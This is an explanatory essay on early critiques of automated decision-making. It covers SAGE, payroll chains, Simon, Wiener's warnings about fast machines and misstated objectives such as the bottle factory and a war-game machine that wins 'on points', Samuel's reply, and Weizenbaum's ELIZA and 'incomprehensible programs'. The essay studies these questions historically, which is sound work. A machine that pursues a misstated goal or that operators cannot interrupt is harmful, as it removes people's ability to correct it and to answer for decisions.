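# Early critiques of automated decision-making, and whether chains of machines exclude human values

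## What decisions were computers being given in the 1960s and 1970s?

Automated decision-making means letting a machine's output settle a choice about a person or an action. It became a practical matter in the 1950s, when armed forces, government departments and large companies began to buy electronic computers. During the 1960s and 1970s, some scientists and social critics argued that human judgement is lost when people hand decisions to computers, and that more is lost when one computer's output goes straight into another. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), was among the first of these critics. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became one of the best known.

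American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Only very large organisations could afford one. *Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011) lists the main users as the US government, for weapons calculations, census data and Social Security payments, and insurance companies and banks, for data processing. These organisations also used their computers to centralise and expand their records on individuals. Most people would have encountered computers only through the cheques and bills they printed, if at all.

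### The terms, worked through on a loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank's computer gives her points for her income, her years in the same job and the debts she has repaid, and subtracts points for missed payments. If the total falls below a cutoff, the computer prints "refuse" and a clerk signs the letter.

A decision is automated if the machine's output settles it, even if a clerk signs the result. Calculation means reaching a result by applying rules or weights that somebody fixed beforehand, as in adding up a loan applicant's points. Judgement means weighing a particular case, including anything the rules don't cover, and answering for the result. A loan officer uses judgement if he learns that an applicant missed her payments during three months in hospital, decides that this tells him little about next year, and lends her the money on his own responsibility. Judgement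 in this sense can still be mistaken or biased.

The distinction between the two is not sharp, because somebody chose the points and may have thought hard about them. But that person was thinking about applicants in general, some time earlier, and did not know about the woman in hospital. Much of the dispute is about whether the earlier thinking is enough. The critics doubted it because they thought fixed rules tend to miss human values, meaning what people care about in an outcome or in how someone reaches it, such as mercy, fairness and dignity.

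A machine-to-machine chain is a series of systems in which one system's output is the next one's input and no person reviews the step between. In the example, the bank's computer gets its list of missed payments from a credit bureau's computer, which got it from a shop's billing system. The bank's refusal goes back to the bureau, where a second bank's computer reads it the next month. If the shop credited one of the customer's payments to the wrong account, the mistake reaches both banks, even though every computer after the shop's is working as its designers intended.

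### Radar, payrolls and highways

The most ambitious real chain of the period was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which MIT built for the US Air Force. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up for the purpose, traces the project to the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. A committee of scientists under the physicist George Valley found that Soviet bombers could fly low and slip between the widely spaced American radars. The only remedy available in 1950 was to put many more radars on the ground, close together. Somebody or something then had to combine the signals from all those radars while the bombers were still in the air, and the committee wanted a central computer to do it. The narrator of *In Your Defense*, an Air Force film transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2017), explains that a computer was needed because, in a mass raid, the bombers might arrive before people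 could work out their tracks, "and then it would be too late to act."

Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *Sage A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, describe the system's direction centres, each covering a region called a sector. Radars sent digital data over telephone lines directly into a centre's computer. The computer converted the reports to a single set of positions, followed each aircraft, generated guidance orders and sent them to interceptor aircraft and missiles. When an aircraft crossed into the next sector, the computer automatically passed its track to the neighbouring centre. A program of 75,000 instructions controlled all this, and the fastest functions, including weapons guidance, took only several seconds.

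More than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen worked in each centre, because the designers explicitly wanted people to make "tactical judgments", such as identifying an aircraft or committing a weapon. SAGE did not decide by itself to shoot, so the "semi" in its name was accurate. But an officer judged a picture that the computer had already filtered. The computer could also force urgent displays onto his screen, and it could reject an action he entered and show him why. He exercised judgement at one point in a long series of calculations, with a few minutes to decide and no practical way to check the earlier steps. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, SAGE became fully operational in 1963, with 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres, and ran until 1983. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that by 1963 the main threat had already moved from bombers to missiles.

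Business computing was duller, but far more people depended on it. The historian Thomas Haigh explains how a company of the late 1950s ran its payroll. The computer's fast memory could hold only a simple program, some running totals and one employee record at a time, so programmers split the job into perhaps ten or twenty "runs". Each run read the tape produced by an earlier run and did one small thing to every record, such as deducting union dues from a weekly wage already calculated. Each pay cheque was therefore the result of a chain of programs. Firms were also trying to pass data directly from one office machine to another, on punched cards or paper tape, instead of having clerks retype it. Head offices could send orders by teletype straight to distant warehouses. This saved time and prevented copying errors, but it also removed the clerk who might have noticed, while retyping an order,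 that it made no sense.

Hardly anyone would mind losing the human judgement involved in deducting union dues. Social Security payments also apply fixed rules to a stored record, but a wrong entry there can leave a pensioner without money. Corporate ambitions went well beyond payroll too. From 1959, consultants and corporate staff promoted the "management information system", a single system for the whole firm with models that would immediately show how any decision affected profits. Haigh concludes that nobody managed to build one in the 1960s. Critics were often responding to promoters' claims as much as to existing machines.

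Computers also informed government decisions through systems analysis, which used formal models to compare policies by cost and measured effect. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, made it a regular part of how the Pentagon chose weapons. By the end of the decade, New York City had brought in analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with roots in Air Force planning, to study its own services. The computer usually advised and an official decided, but critics objected to what the models left out. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), in *Fortune*, summarised a *Science* article in which David L. Johnson, of the University of Washington, and Arthur L. Kobler, a Seattle psychologist, gave the example of a new highway. A computer can plot the route by a routine calculation from physical factors, but it will not account for whether the road makes a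 place ugly unless someone has programmed it to. An official who then approves the cheapest route also makes a choice about ugliness without realising it.

### Could computers take the hard decisions as well?

The critics' most formidable opponent was Herbert Simon, who studied organisations at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and helped found artificial intelligence. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon (1960) distinguished programmed from nonprogrammed decisions. A decision is programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is new, poorly structured or so important that no stock procedure will do. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

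Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in the mid-1960s, give examples that fit the scale well: payroll at the programmed end, factory scheduling in the middle, and a decision to expand a plant at the other end. They also describe how decisions move along the scale. A new problem reaches the top of a company in a vague form, the executives define it, and if it keeps coming back they pass it down to people who turn it into a routine. Computers had begun to speed this up. From about 1955, they write, firms used computers to program tasks such as inventory control, some of which people had done by judgement and some of which nobody had done at all.

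Simon expected computers to reach the nonprogrammed end as well. In a 1958 article that Klahr and Leavitt quote, he and his colleague Allen Newell announced that computers were about to take on the core of a manager's work, "the exercise of judgment and intuition". They based this on a new kind of program, which they called heuristic. Whereas an ordinary program follows a procedure that is sure to give the answer, a heuristic program uses rules of thumb to search the most likely possibilities first. It can therefore tackle problems too large to search completely, but it is sometimes wrong. Newell and Simon believed that human judgement was much the same process.

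The Logic Theory Program, written by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw in 1956, found proofs for theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one of them shorter than the original. Another program, by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT, imitated an investment officer at a trust company, and in several tests it predicted his portfolios down to the names and numbers of shares. This is impressive because picking shares for a client seems a clear case of judgement. But Burck, who reports it, gives no figures for the accuracy, and even if a program can predict what the officer will buy, he still has to answer to the client. Simon's predicted dates for progress were also much too early. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by this in 1964, when the best programs played no better than an advanced novice. A computer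 first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997.

An abstract from RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) concludes, as many people did from such work, that the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on "the economic and other consequences of the change" as programmers solved the technical problems. Much of the critics' writing was about the consequences that weren't economic.

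In "Management in the 1980s", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, of the University of Chicago's business school, forecast that computers would automate the decisions of middle managers and that most of those managers would disappear. Haigh reports that they pictured the company as a football balanced on top of a pyramid, with an enlarged group of executives and researchers in the football and the routine workforce in the pyramid. Senior managers would spend most of their time adjusting the systems that made decisions, and would make few individual decisions.

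This was a poor forecast of employment. Leavitt conceded in his article with Klahr that computers had not eliminated middle managers, though he pointed out that it was still 1966, not 1986. Drucker was harsher in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, writing that the middle-management boom began just as experts were predicting the end of middle management, and that it lasted twenty years. Large companies did cut staff after the early 1980s, and many people credited computers, but *Middle Management Downsizing*, a later study in *Management Science*, describes thirty years of inconsistent findings, including evidence that information technology increased the number of middle managers. Employment trends don't show who was making the decisions, because a company can keep all its managers and have them pass on what the computer prints.

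### Jobs, privacy and judgement

People in the 1960s often conflated several distinct complaints about computers. In the loan example, the loan officer may lose his job, the woman loses privacy because the credit bureau holds a file on her that she has never seen, and judgement is lost because nobody considers her stay in hospital. Any of these can happen without the others. The bank could keep the officer but forbid him to depart from the score, or it could score her only on facts she was happy to give. The subject here is the loss of judgement.

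Unemployment got most of the attention at the time. Hong describes a long public argument between optimists, who expected automation to free workers from drudgery, and pessimists, who expected it to replace them or make them part of the machinery. Writers like Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford also attacked technology itself, because they thought efficiency was crowding out humane aims. These two debates could easily have drawn attention away from the narrower fear about computers making decisions.

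Gilbert Burck's *Fortune* article of October 1964 shows that criticism of automated decision-making had reached the business press well before Weizenbaum's best-known work. Burck described three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become clever enough to humiliate mankind, and that their tidy answers would "beguile men into abdicating" important decisions, including moral and social ones. For the third fear he relied on Johnson and Kobler, who argued that a computer turns people's assumptions into a neat, consistent verdict without visible hesitation, which tempts people to skip the value judgements and treat the machine as responsible. They added that military computers might soon react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to judge anything.

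Burck also quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who argued that human thinking develops over a lifetime, is closely tied to feeling, and serves many motives at once, even when a person believes he is attending to one thing. A program works only on the problem it is given. This does no harm in technical work, where success is fairly easy to define. It matters a great deal in social, military or moral decisions, because people expect a decision-maker to do the right thing in circumstances nobody anticipated, while a computer can deal only with those its programmer anticipated.

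Neisser's case depends on machines being worse at making decisions than people. He said that if they thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. Burck agreed, and wrote that the worry about abdication would be "academic" if computers ever surpassed the human mind, since their judgements would then be better too. Someone who objects to automated decisions because the machine is crude should therefore drop the objection when the machine improves, but someone who thinks a person ought to answer for refusing a loan would have no such reason to drop it.

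Burck was not much alarmed. He called the warnings one-sided and said they came from "supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience, which was a fair criticism of the highway example. He took the warnings as a sign that people would be careful, but this argument is weak because people often ignore warnings. He also argued that competition would punish any company that surrendered its responsibility to a machine. This has some force for a manufacturer whose computer sets foolish prices, but little for a bank that turns away a few good borrowers along with many bad ones, and none for an air defence system or a benefits office, which have no competitors.

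His best argument was that a computer forces people to state their problem more fully than ever before, so they can hardly miss what their program leaves out. Anyone who has tried to write down a rule for a decision they normally make by feel will recognise this. The argument works best when the people who write the program also rely on it. The officers at a SAGE console, however, relied on 75,000 instructions written by others.

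## Why did Norbert Wiener think people could lose control of machines they had built?

Burck's best argument, that people who write a program can hardly miss what it leaves out, assumes that they know what the program will do. Norbert Wiener had denied this four years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article that grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine's owners cannot always step in and change what it is doing. He was responding to people who concluded that owners always can, because nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

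Wiener had studied control systems since the Second World War, when he helped design an anti-aircraft gun. In *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum traces cybernetics and its central idea, feedback, to that work. A system has feedback if it measures the results of its own actions and uses the measurements to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does. Much of the 1960 article is about what happens when a machine acts and the people in charge get their feedback too late or not at all.

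### Finishing before anyone understands

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, given enough time. But a computer doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to escape their control. It is faster and more precise than they are over a limited range of tasks, so it can finish a job before anyone understands how it is doing it, when criticism is too late to prevent anything. He compared the operator to a driver who sees the danger but reacts too late to keep the car from hitting a wall.

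People control a machine only if they can work out what it is doing and stop it before it does irreversible damage. They can lose control even of a machine that isn't clever and doesn't want anything. The same error can therefore be harmless in one job and disastrous in another. If a payroll program prints wrong cheques all night, the company can correct them the next week, but nobody can recall a missile that has already hit an aircraft. Fast trading programs, which came later, fall in between.

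Wiener argued that an off switch, the obvious remedy, is not enough if the operator lacks the information to know when to use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a neurological disorder. A patient may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. The officer at a SAGE console was in a similar situation because he had only the computer's picture to go on.

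### The checkers program

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM. A computer cannot examine every line of play in checkers, since, as Burck reports, a game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices. The program therefore looked some way ahead and judged how good the resulting positions were. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book of 1964 about cybernetics and religion, explains how a program of this kind can choose a move. In the simplest version it adds up a few features of the position, each with a weight:

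score = (a × command of squares) + (b × mobility) + (c × pieces)

Wiener suggests weights of 9 for command, 4 for mobility and 4 for number of pieces as a possible starting point. Suppose one move would gain command of two squares and nothing else, and another would gain command of one square, one point of mobility and two pieces. The first move scores 18 and the second 21, so the program chooses the second.

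A program with fixed weights always plays in the same style, so an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it. Samuel's program also learned. Wiener describes how a learning program reviews the record of past games and changes the weights to give higher scores to the kinds of position that occurred mostly in games it won. If the weights become 10, 3 and 2, the first move scores 20 and the second 17, so the program now leaves the two pieces alone. The programmer wrote the procedure for changing the weights but did not pick the new weights or foresee the move.

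Wiener wrote in his article that such a program was markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He conceded in the book that Samuel had been no expert, and that Samuel could beat the program again after some instruction and practice. This fits the argument about speed quite well, because Samuel came to understand how to beat his program only after it had been winning for some time.

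Wiener went too far, though, when he concluded that these machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could have switched off the computer whenever he liked, and winning at checkers was what he had built the program to do. He had lost only the ability to predict its play. He could have printed out the weights, but seeing that one had gone from 9 to 10 would not have told him how the program would play a position he had never seen. Wiener thought this would be a general result of such programming, and that designers and operators would no longer understand many of the steps by which a machine reached its conclusions. Weizenbaum later used this point in his argument about programs that nobody understands.

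### Getting exactly what one asked for

Checkers has rules that determine who has won, but most of what people want from machines has no such rules. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles until its owner is bankrupt, with an enormous stock he cannot sell, and he learns only then that he should have stopped six months earlier. A foreman with the same instructions would probably have told him that the warehouse was full. The factory works as programmed, but its stated objective was to make bottles, while the owner wanted profit. For a long time, making bottles had also been profitable.

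The owner in this example is ruined because he gave the factory the wrong goal and then did not look in the warehouse, which he could have done on any day of the six months. This shows that a badly stated objective can do harm even when the machine is not fast. A fast machine can also do harm if it malfunctions, even when its objective is well stated.

Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants people what they ask for and nothing else. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a charm to wish for £200, but doesn't think to add that he wants his son to live. A representative of the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son, and offers the family £200 in consolation.

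His most serious example was nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite possible that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. A learning machine needs a record to learn from, and humanity would probably be dead before there was a long enough record of real nuclear wars. The machine would have to learn from war games instead, which need rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "on points" but destroys the nation. In *God and Golem, Inc.* Wiener added that war games have always lagged behind real warfare and that there are no experts in atomic war, so nobody could say whether the rules were right. He had no evidence that either superpower was building such a machine, and wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption.

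Learning machines make the problem worse because they can learn only where there is a clear measure of success. Wiener contrasted checkers with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where a player cannot learn to win because the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning. An organisation that wants to automate a task like that croquet game has to invent a score for it, even if what people care about has never had one. Wiener thought vague goals had done little harm before because people lacked the technical means to carry them out very far.

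Wiener joined the two arguments in what has become the best-known sentence of the article. If people use a machine that they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The worst case is a machine that has the wrong objective and that nobody can interrupt. If people notice a wrong objective in time and can correct it, it is only a nuisance. A machine that nobody can interrupt is no great danger as long as its objective is right and it works properly.

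This suggests two kinds of remedy. Wiener had more faith in the first, which is to let people intervene while the machine is running. People usually get what they want in stages, comparing each result with what they expected and turning back if they have to. If they can inspect a machine's work only at the end, they must foresee every step, which he thought people do badly. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle by which he could take over. The second remedy is a "failsafe" device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener doubted these devices because engineers can design one only for a danger they have already recognised. The owner of the bottle factory could have installed a gauge that stopped production when the warehouse was full, but only if he had already thought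 of the problem.

### Unwillingness to decide

By 1964 Wiener was also worried that people might choose not to control machines they could control. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published by U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and that it came from intellectual laziness. People would be in trouble if they let a machine decide how they would use it, out of "overworship of the machine or unwillingness to make decisions". He added that if people turned out to be less smart than the machine, they would have committed suicide rather than been assassinated by it.

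*God and Golem, Inc.* gives a harsher account of why people hand decisions to machines. Wiener described a type of manager or engineer, the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines partly because they are fast and accurate, and partly because they never answer back. He also wants to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision to superiors he cannot question, or to a device that he does not fully understand but that seems objective. Wiener compared this to giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges, and he expected the official who started an atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. He admitted that this wish to avoid responsibility is hard to establish in any particular case.

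Neither of his earlier remedies would help much here. An official with plenty of time, a well-stated objective and a way to intervene may still prefer to let the machine decide, because then the decision isn't his.

When the interviewer asked whether people were using computers intelligently, Wiener replied that they were "in 10 per cent of the cases". He said that it takes intelligence to know what to give the machine, and that many people were buying computers in place of intelligence they didn't have. He offered no count to support the 10 per cent figure. When asked about unintelligent uses of automation, he agreed that there were some but said that examples were not his field.

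Wiener wanted people to divide work carefully with computers, not to give them up. He told U.S. News & World Report that computers were better than people at bookkeeping and selling tickets, and that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build them. In translation, he suggested, a computer could offer many versions of each sentence and a human translator could choose among them, which would involve the translator well before the text was finished. He thought the same approach was even more important in medicine, where a machine that completed diagnoses without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. For nuclear weapons, he told the magazine, people needed systems that would show the consequences of pushing the button in many different circumstances, and would show in particular when not to push it.

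### Samuel's reply

One comparison in the 1960 article did suggest that machines might have wishes of their own. A slave-owner wants his slave to be obedient, but also intelligent enough to be useful, and Wiener argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. He was sure that many clever Greek slaves had dominated duller Roman masters. He then turned directly to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines would take control of mankind.

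The Greek slave is the weakest of Wiener's examples. The slave got the better of his master because he had purposes of his own, and Wiener had not shown that a machine has any. The comparison still partly holds, because a good helper takes steps that its master could not have specified, so the more useful it is, the less of its behaviour the master has chosen. But the checkers program already shows this, so the argument does not need the slave example.

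Samuel, whose program had supplied Wiener's best evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he said, only what people put into a machine comes out of it. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as computers.

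Newell and Simon would not have found the second option absurd, since Burck reports that they held a man to be neither more nor less determinate than a computer. But Samuel's argument is a good answer to the comparison with a slave and to Butler, because he had written the program himself and was entitled to say that it had no desire to beat him.

Samuel's account of where a machine's intentions come from does not answer the bottle factory example, because Wiener could have accepted all of it. The programmer intended to make as many bottles as possible, and the rules he specified produced the subsidiary intentions of ordering more glass, running the machines at night and filling the warehouse. Carrying out those intentions bankrupts the owner, even though the factory wants nothing. The same is true of the monkey's paw in the story, which has no plans of its own and does harm only because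 it grants the wish as worded. Wiener did invite the misunderstanding by also retelling the tale of the fisherman and the genie, in which the genie has a will of its own and threatens to kill the fisherman.

Samuel's argument about will does not answer Wiener's argument about speed either, and his own explanation of the checkers results supports Wiener. He told Burck that the program beat him without using any techniques unknown to people. It won, he said, because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. This explanation makes the machine seem less impressive, as Samuel intended, but a person who would need years to repeat the analysis cannot check it before the program moves.

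Samuel and Wiener disagreed about how well people would understand the machines they built. Samuel expected programs that would modify their own rules, and even programs that would design more powerful machines. He insisted to Burck that no machine could do these things until somebody had shown it how, that people would have to understand more in order to show it, and that their control would grow with their understanding. But people can understand how a program learns without understanding what it has learned. Wiener agreed in *God and Golem, Inc.* that, in one sense, a designer builds in all of a machine's unexpected intelligence. But a designer who had also foreseen all its new habits would have had no trouble beating it, and for a time Samuel could not beat his own program.

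### Did Samuel change his mind?

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that the new field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and two years later he was still scoffing at the idea that machines would acquire wills. Nearly two decades later, the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier paper by Wiener, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". In drafts of his comments, Samuel (1981) called the paper level-headed on the whole and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article, in which he saw "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress.

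Samuel attributed the earlier paper to Wiener's "complacency in 1952", but that complacency is doubtful. Bynum points out that Wiener was already warning about game-playing computers in military strategy in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

Samuel's view of the outcome was better supported, since by 1981 no machine had caused the kind of catastrophe Wiener feared. This is evidence against the view that such a catastrophe was close. It is weaker evidence against a warning about what would happen if people let a machine decide whether to launch, because that warning can be sound even if people never do so. Samuel did not discuss the war game or the bottle factory in these drafts.

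His opinion of the machines themselves had risen. In 1964 he thought that someone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. In 1981 he wrote that new chips had greatly narrowed the gap between computer and brain, and that computers had a millionfold advantage in speed. He added that these developments would have made Wiener more anxious.

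Samuel also quoted one passage from the earlier paper with approval. In it, Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine were merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, not those of an independent will. Samuel said that this was still true, and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. Wiener had said much the same in 1964, when he spoke of suicide. A factory that makes unsaleable bottles because its owner stated the goal carelessly is a fair example of such a shortcoming, but the fact that the owner was at fault does not save him from bankruptcy.

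## Why did Joseph Weizenbaum hold that some decisions should never be given to a computer?

Wiener wanted people to state their goals carefully and keep some means of interrupting a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) went further in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, arguing that people should keep certain decisions from computers even if a computer could get them right, because it would still lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. Before he moved to MIT in 1963, Weizenbaum had helped General Electric automate cheque handling for the Bank of America. His doubts about computers began with a program he wrote himself.

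### ELIZA

Between 1964 and 1966, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that let a person hold a typed conversation with a computer in English. It had two parts, a language analyser and a script. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encourages patients to talk by reflecting their own statements back to them. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum and the program, explains that ELIZA looked up each word of a sentence in a dictionary of keywords and built its reply by a rule attached to the keyword. The keyword "everybody" ranked above "I", so a sentence containing both could produce the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA typed the statement back with "your" in place of "my". The program had almost no information about the world, so Weizenbaum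 chose the psychiatric interview, in which a therapist can plausibly pretend to know almost nothing.

Weizenbaum did not want to deceive anyone for long. In a 1962 article on making a computer appear intelligent, he proposed a mock measure of such programs' success, which multiplied the percentage of observers they fooled by the time those observers took to catch on. He explained the trick in that article, and he published ELIZA's method too.

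The explanation did not have the effect Weizenbaum expected. In the introduction to his book, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, so she surely knew what it was. But after typing a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everybody's conversations with the program overnight, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

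Some psychiatrists also saw DOCTOR as the beginning of automatic therapy. Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that one computer might treat several hundred patients an hour in hospitals short of therapists. They said that the program needed more work and that a human therapist would still help design and run the system. But they described this therapist as an information processor with a set of decision rules, and that disturbed Weizenbaum more than the proposal itself. He had assumed that a therapist helps by entering into the patient's experience and recognising it from his own. He wondered what a psychiatrist who saw himself as following rules could think he was doing with a patient.

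Other people believed ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language, although Weizenbaum had tried to say in his paper that no general solution was possible. He inferred that the public would make bad decisions about computers because it would base those decisions on powers that computers didn't have.

These are anecdotes about a secretary, some colleagues and some enthusiasts, and nobody had measured whether DOCTOR helped or harmed patients. The anecdotes do show that people may trust a machine for reasons unrelated to what it can do. Weizenbaum first hoped to settle the matter in a short, serious article. He wrote one, but he kept thinking about the questions and went on to write the book.

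### Programs with no authors

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, published in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) contrasted two kinds of program that contain a great deal of knowledge. One kind rested on explicit theories. His examples were DENDRAL, from Stanford University, which worked out the structure of molecules, and MATHLAB, which did applied mathematics. Apart from possible programming errors, a user who thinks one of MATHLAB's results is wrong must disagree with a particular piece of mathematics, which he can look up and dispute.

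Weizenbaum thought that many of the programs that managers, governments and armed forces relied on had no such theory behind them. Teams built them over years, using whatever techniques made them work, and by the time they came into use most of the original programmers had left. Suppose a planning program gives silly results every December, and a programmer fixes this by multiplying one figure by 0.8. Ten years later nobody remembers why the 0.8 is there, and two other parts of the program have come to depend on it. After a few thousand such fixes, the owners have what Weizenbaum's book calls an incomprehensible program, whose behaviour nobody can explain, including the people who wrote it.

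Decisions then follow rules that nobody knows explicitly. The rules also become very hard to change, because any substantial change is likely to break the whole system. Weizenbaum pointed to operating systems that everybody disliked and nobody could replace. Those were only an inconvenience, and he worried more about systems that officials had acquired to help them make decisions, no longer understood, and could not do without.

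Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that people may understand a machine too late for their criticism to matter, and wrote that this situation had arrived. In his own argument, ordinary repairs and staff turnover can leave a patchwork program that nobody can explain, even when an official has months to examine it. The program doesn't have to be fast, or to learn as Samuel's did.

Weizenbaum argued that officials who act on programs they don't understand have abdicated while still believing that they make policy, and that "responsibility has altogether evaporated". When his father settled arguments by telling him "it is written", he could at least read the text, imagine an author, infer the author's values and disagree. He wrote that the Pentagon's systems had no authors in this sense. An official is still to blame for relying on a program he doesn't understand, so responsibility does not evaporate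 entirely. But that is little use to someone who wants to dispute a particular result, because the official can explain why he adopted the program but not why it picked this target or refused this claim.

Weizenbaum gave few details of the systems he had in mind, which included those used to select targets in Vietnam and run war games at the Pentagon. He described one accident, in September 1971, when a programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons at once. The accident shows how far a computer can spread a mistake, but it doesn't show that the program was impossible to understand.

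Weizenbaum's first argument is also limited to programs that don't model robust theories. In another passage, which *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, he wrote that even huge systems need not be incomprehensible if they are models of "very robust theories", and he did not object to DENDRAL.

### Three replies from Stanford

Three Stanford scientists criticised the book in 1976, and two of them, the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had worked on DENDRAL. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) admitted that programs were hard to understand and that many kinds of managers had handed some of their responsibility to technology. He thought that better managers and better programs could fix this. A competent manager, he argued, understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override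 them. A program is less dangerous, even when a poor manager uses it, if it can show its reasoning step by step and answer questions about its assumptions. Buchanan thus accepted most of Weizenbaum's practical argument but treated it as a research problem, asking how a program could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output.

Lederberg was less hopeful about understanding. He expected the harder problems to need programs that grow more and more complex from a human starting point, because people could not write such programs out in detail. He agreed with Weizenbaum that people might gain the power to solve problems this way without understanding them. But he thought nobody should trust such a program merely because its designers were intelligent. Lederberg (1976) called it "another experiment, to be validated only by experience". This is good advice in chemistry,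 where somebody can check whether the program has found the right molecule. It is much less help with a war game because, as Wiener had already pointed out, there is no record of nuclear wars to check one against.

The third critic was John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) argued that when the Defense Department, or anyone else, puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, one should criticise the assumptions rather than blame rationality. But somebody has to find those assumptions first, and Weizenbaum had complained that nobody could find them in patchwork programs.

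### The judge and the psychiatrist

Weizenbaum would have kept computers out of some jobs even if Buchanan's research succeeded and every program could explain itself. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated a remark from his book that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he argued that a computer would acquire its knowledge from experience quite unlike a human's, so its intelligence would always be alien to a certain range of human affairs. His main examples were the work of judges and psychiatrists. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* reproduces, he granted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even make correct ones, but wrote that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

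A judge who sentences a man for stealing medicine for his child may never have stolen anything, but she knows what it is like to be frightened for somebody. A programmer could give a computer every statistic about frightened parents, but on Weizenbaum's view it would still have only a description of a fear it had never felt. The man would therefore have good reason to object to being sentenced by the computer, even if the judge would have given him the same sentence.

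Buchanan reduced Weizenbaum's book to an informal argument with two premises: it is wrong for us to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted that the first premise was as simple as it looks, and gave the example of voting, where everyone wants officials to treat voters as anonymous.

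Weizenbaum allowed exceptions to the principle. In his reply to McCarthy, he said that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from his patient, since otherwise he could not cut into living flesh. But he held that the surgeon should still, somewhere in himself, perceive the patient as a whole person, and that nobody should lead the patient to think of himself as a mere object. This version is easier to defend because it allows detachment as long as someone involved is also capable of seeing the patient as a whole person. A computer treating the patient on its own would not meet that condition, because nobody involved would have that capacity.

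McCarthy attacked the claim that a different experience prevents understanding. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind come to understand the world in much the same way as everybody else, which shows that a mind can do without a good deal of ordinary experience. But they still have parents, get hurt, grow old and know that they will die, and Weizenbaum thought a computer would lack this sort of experience.

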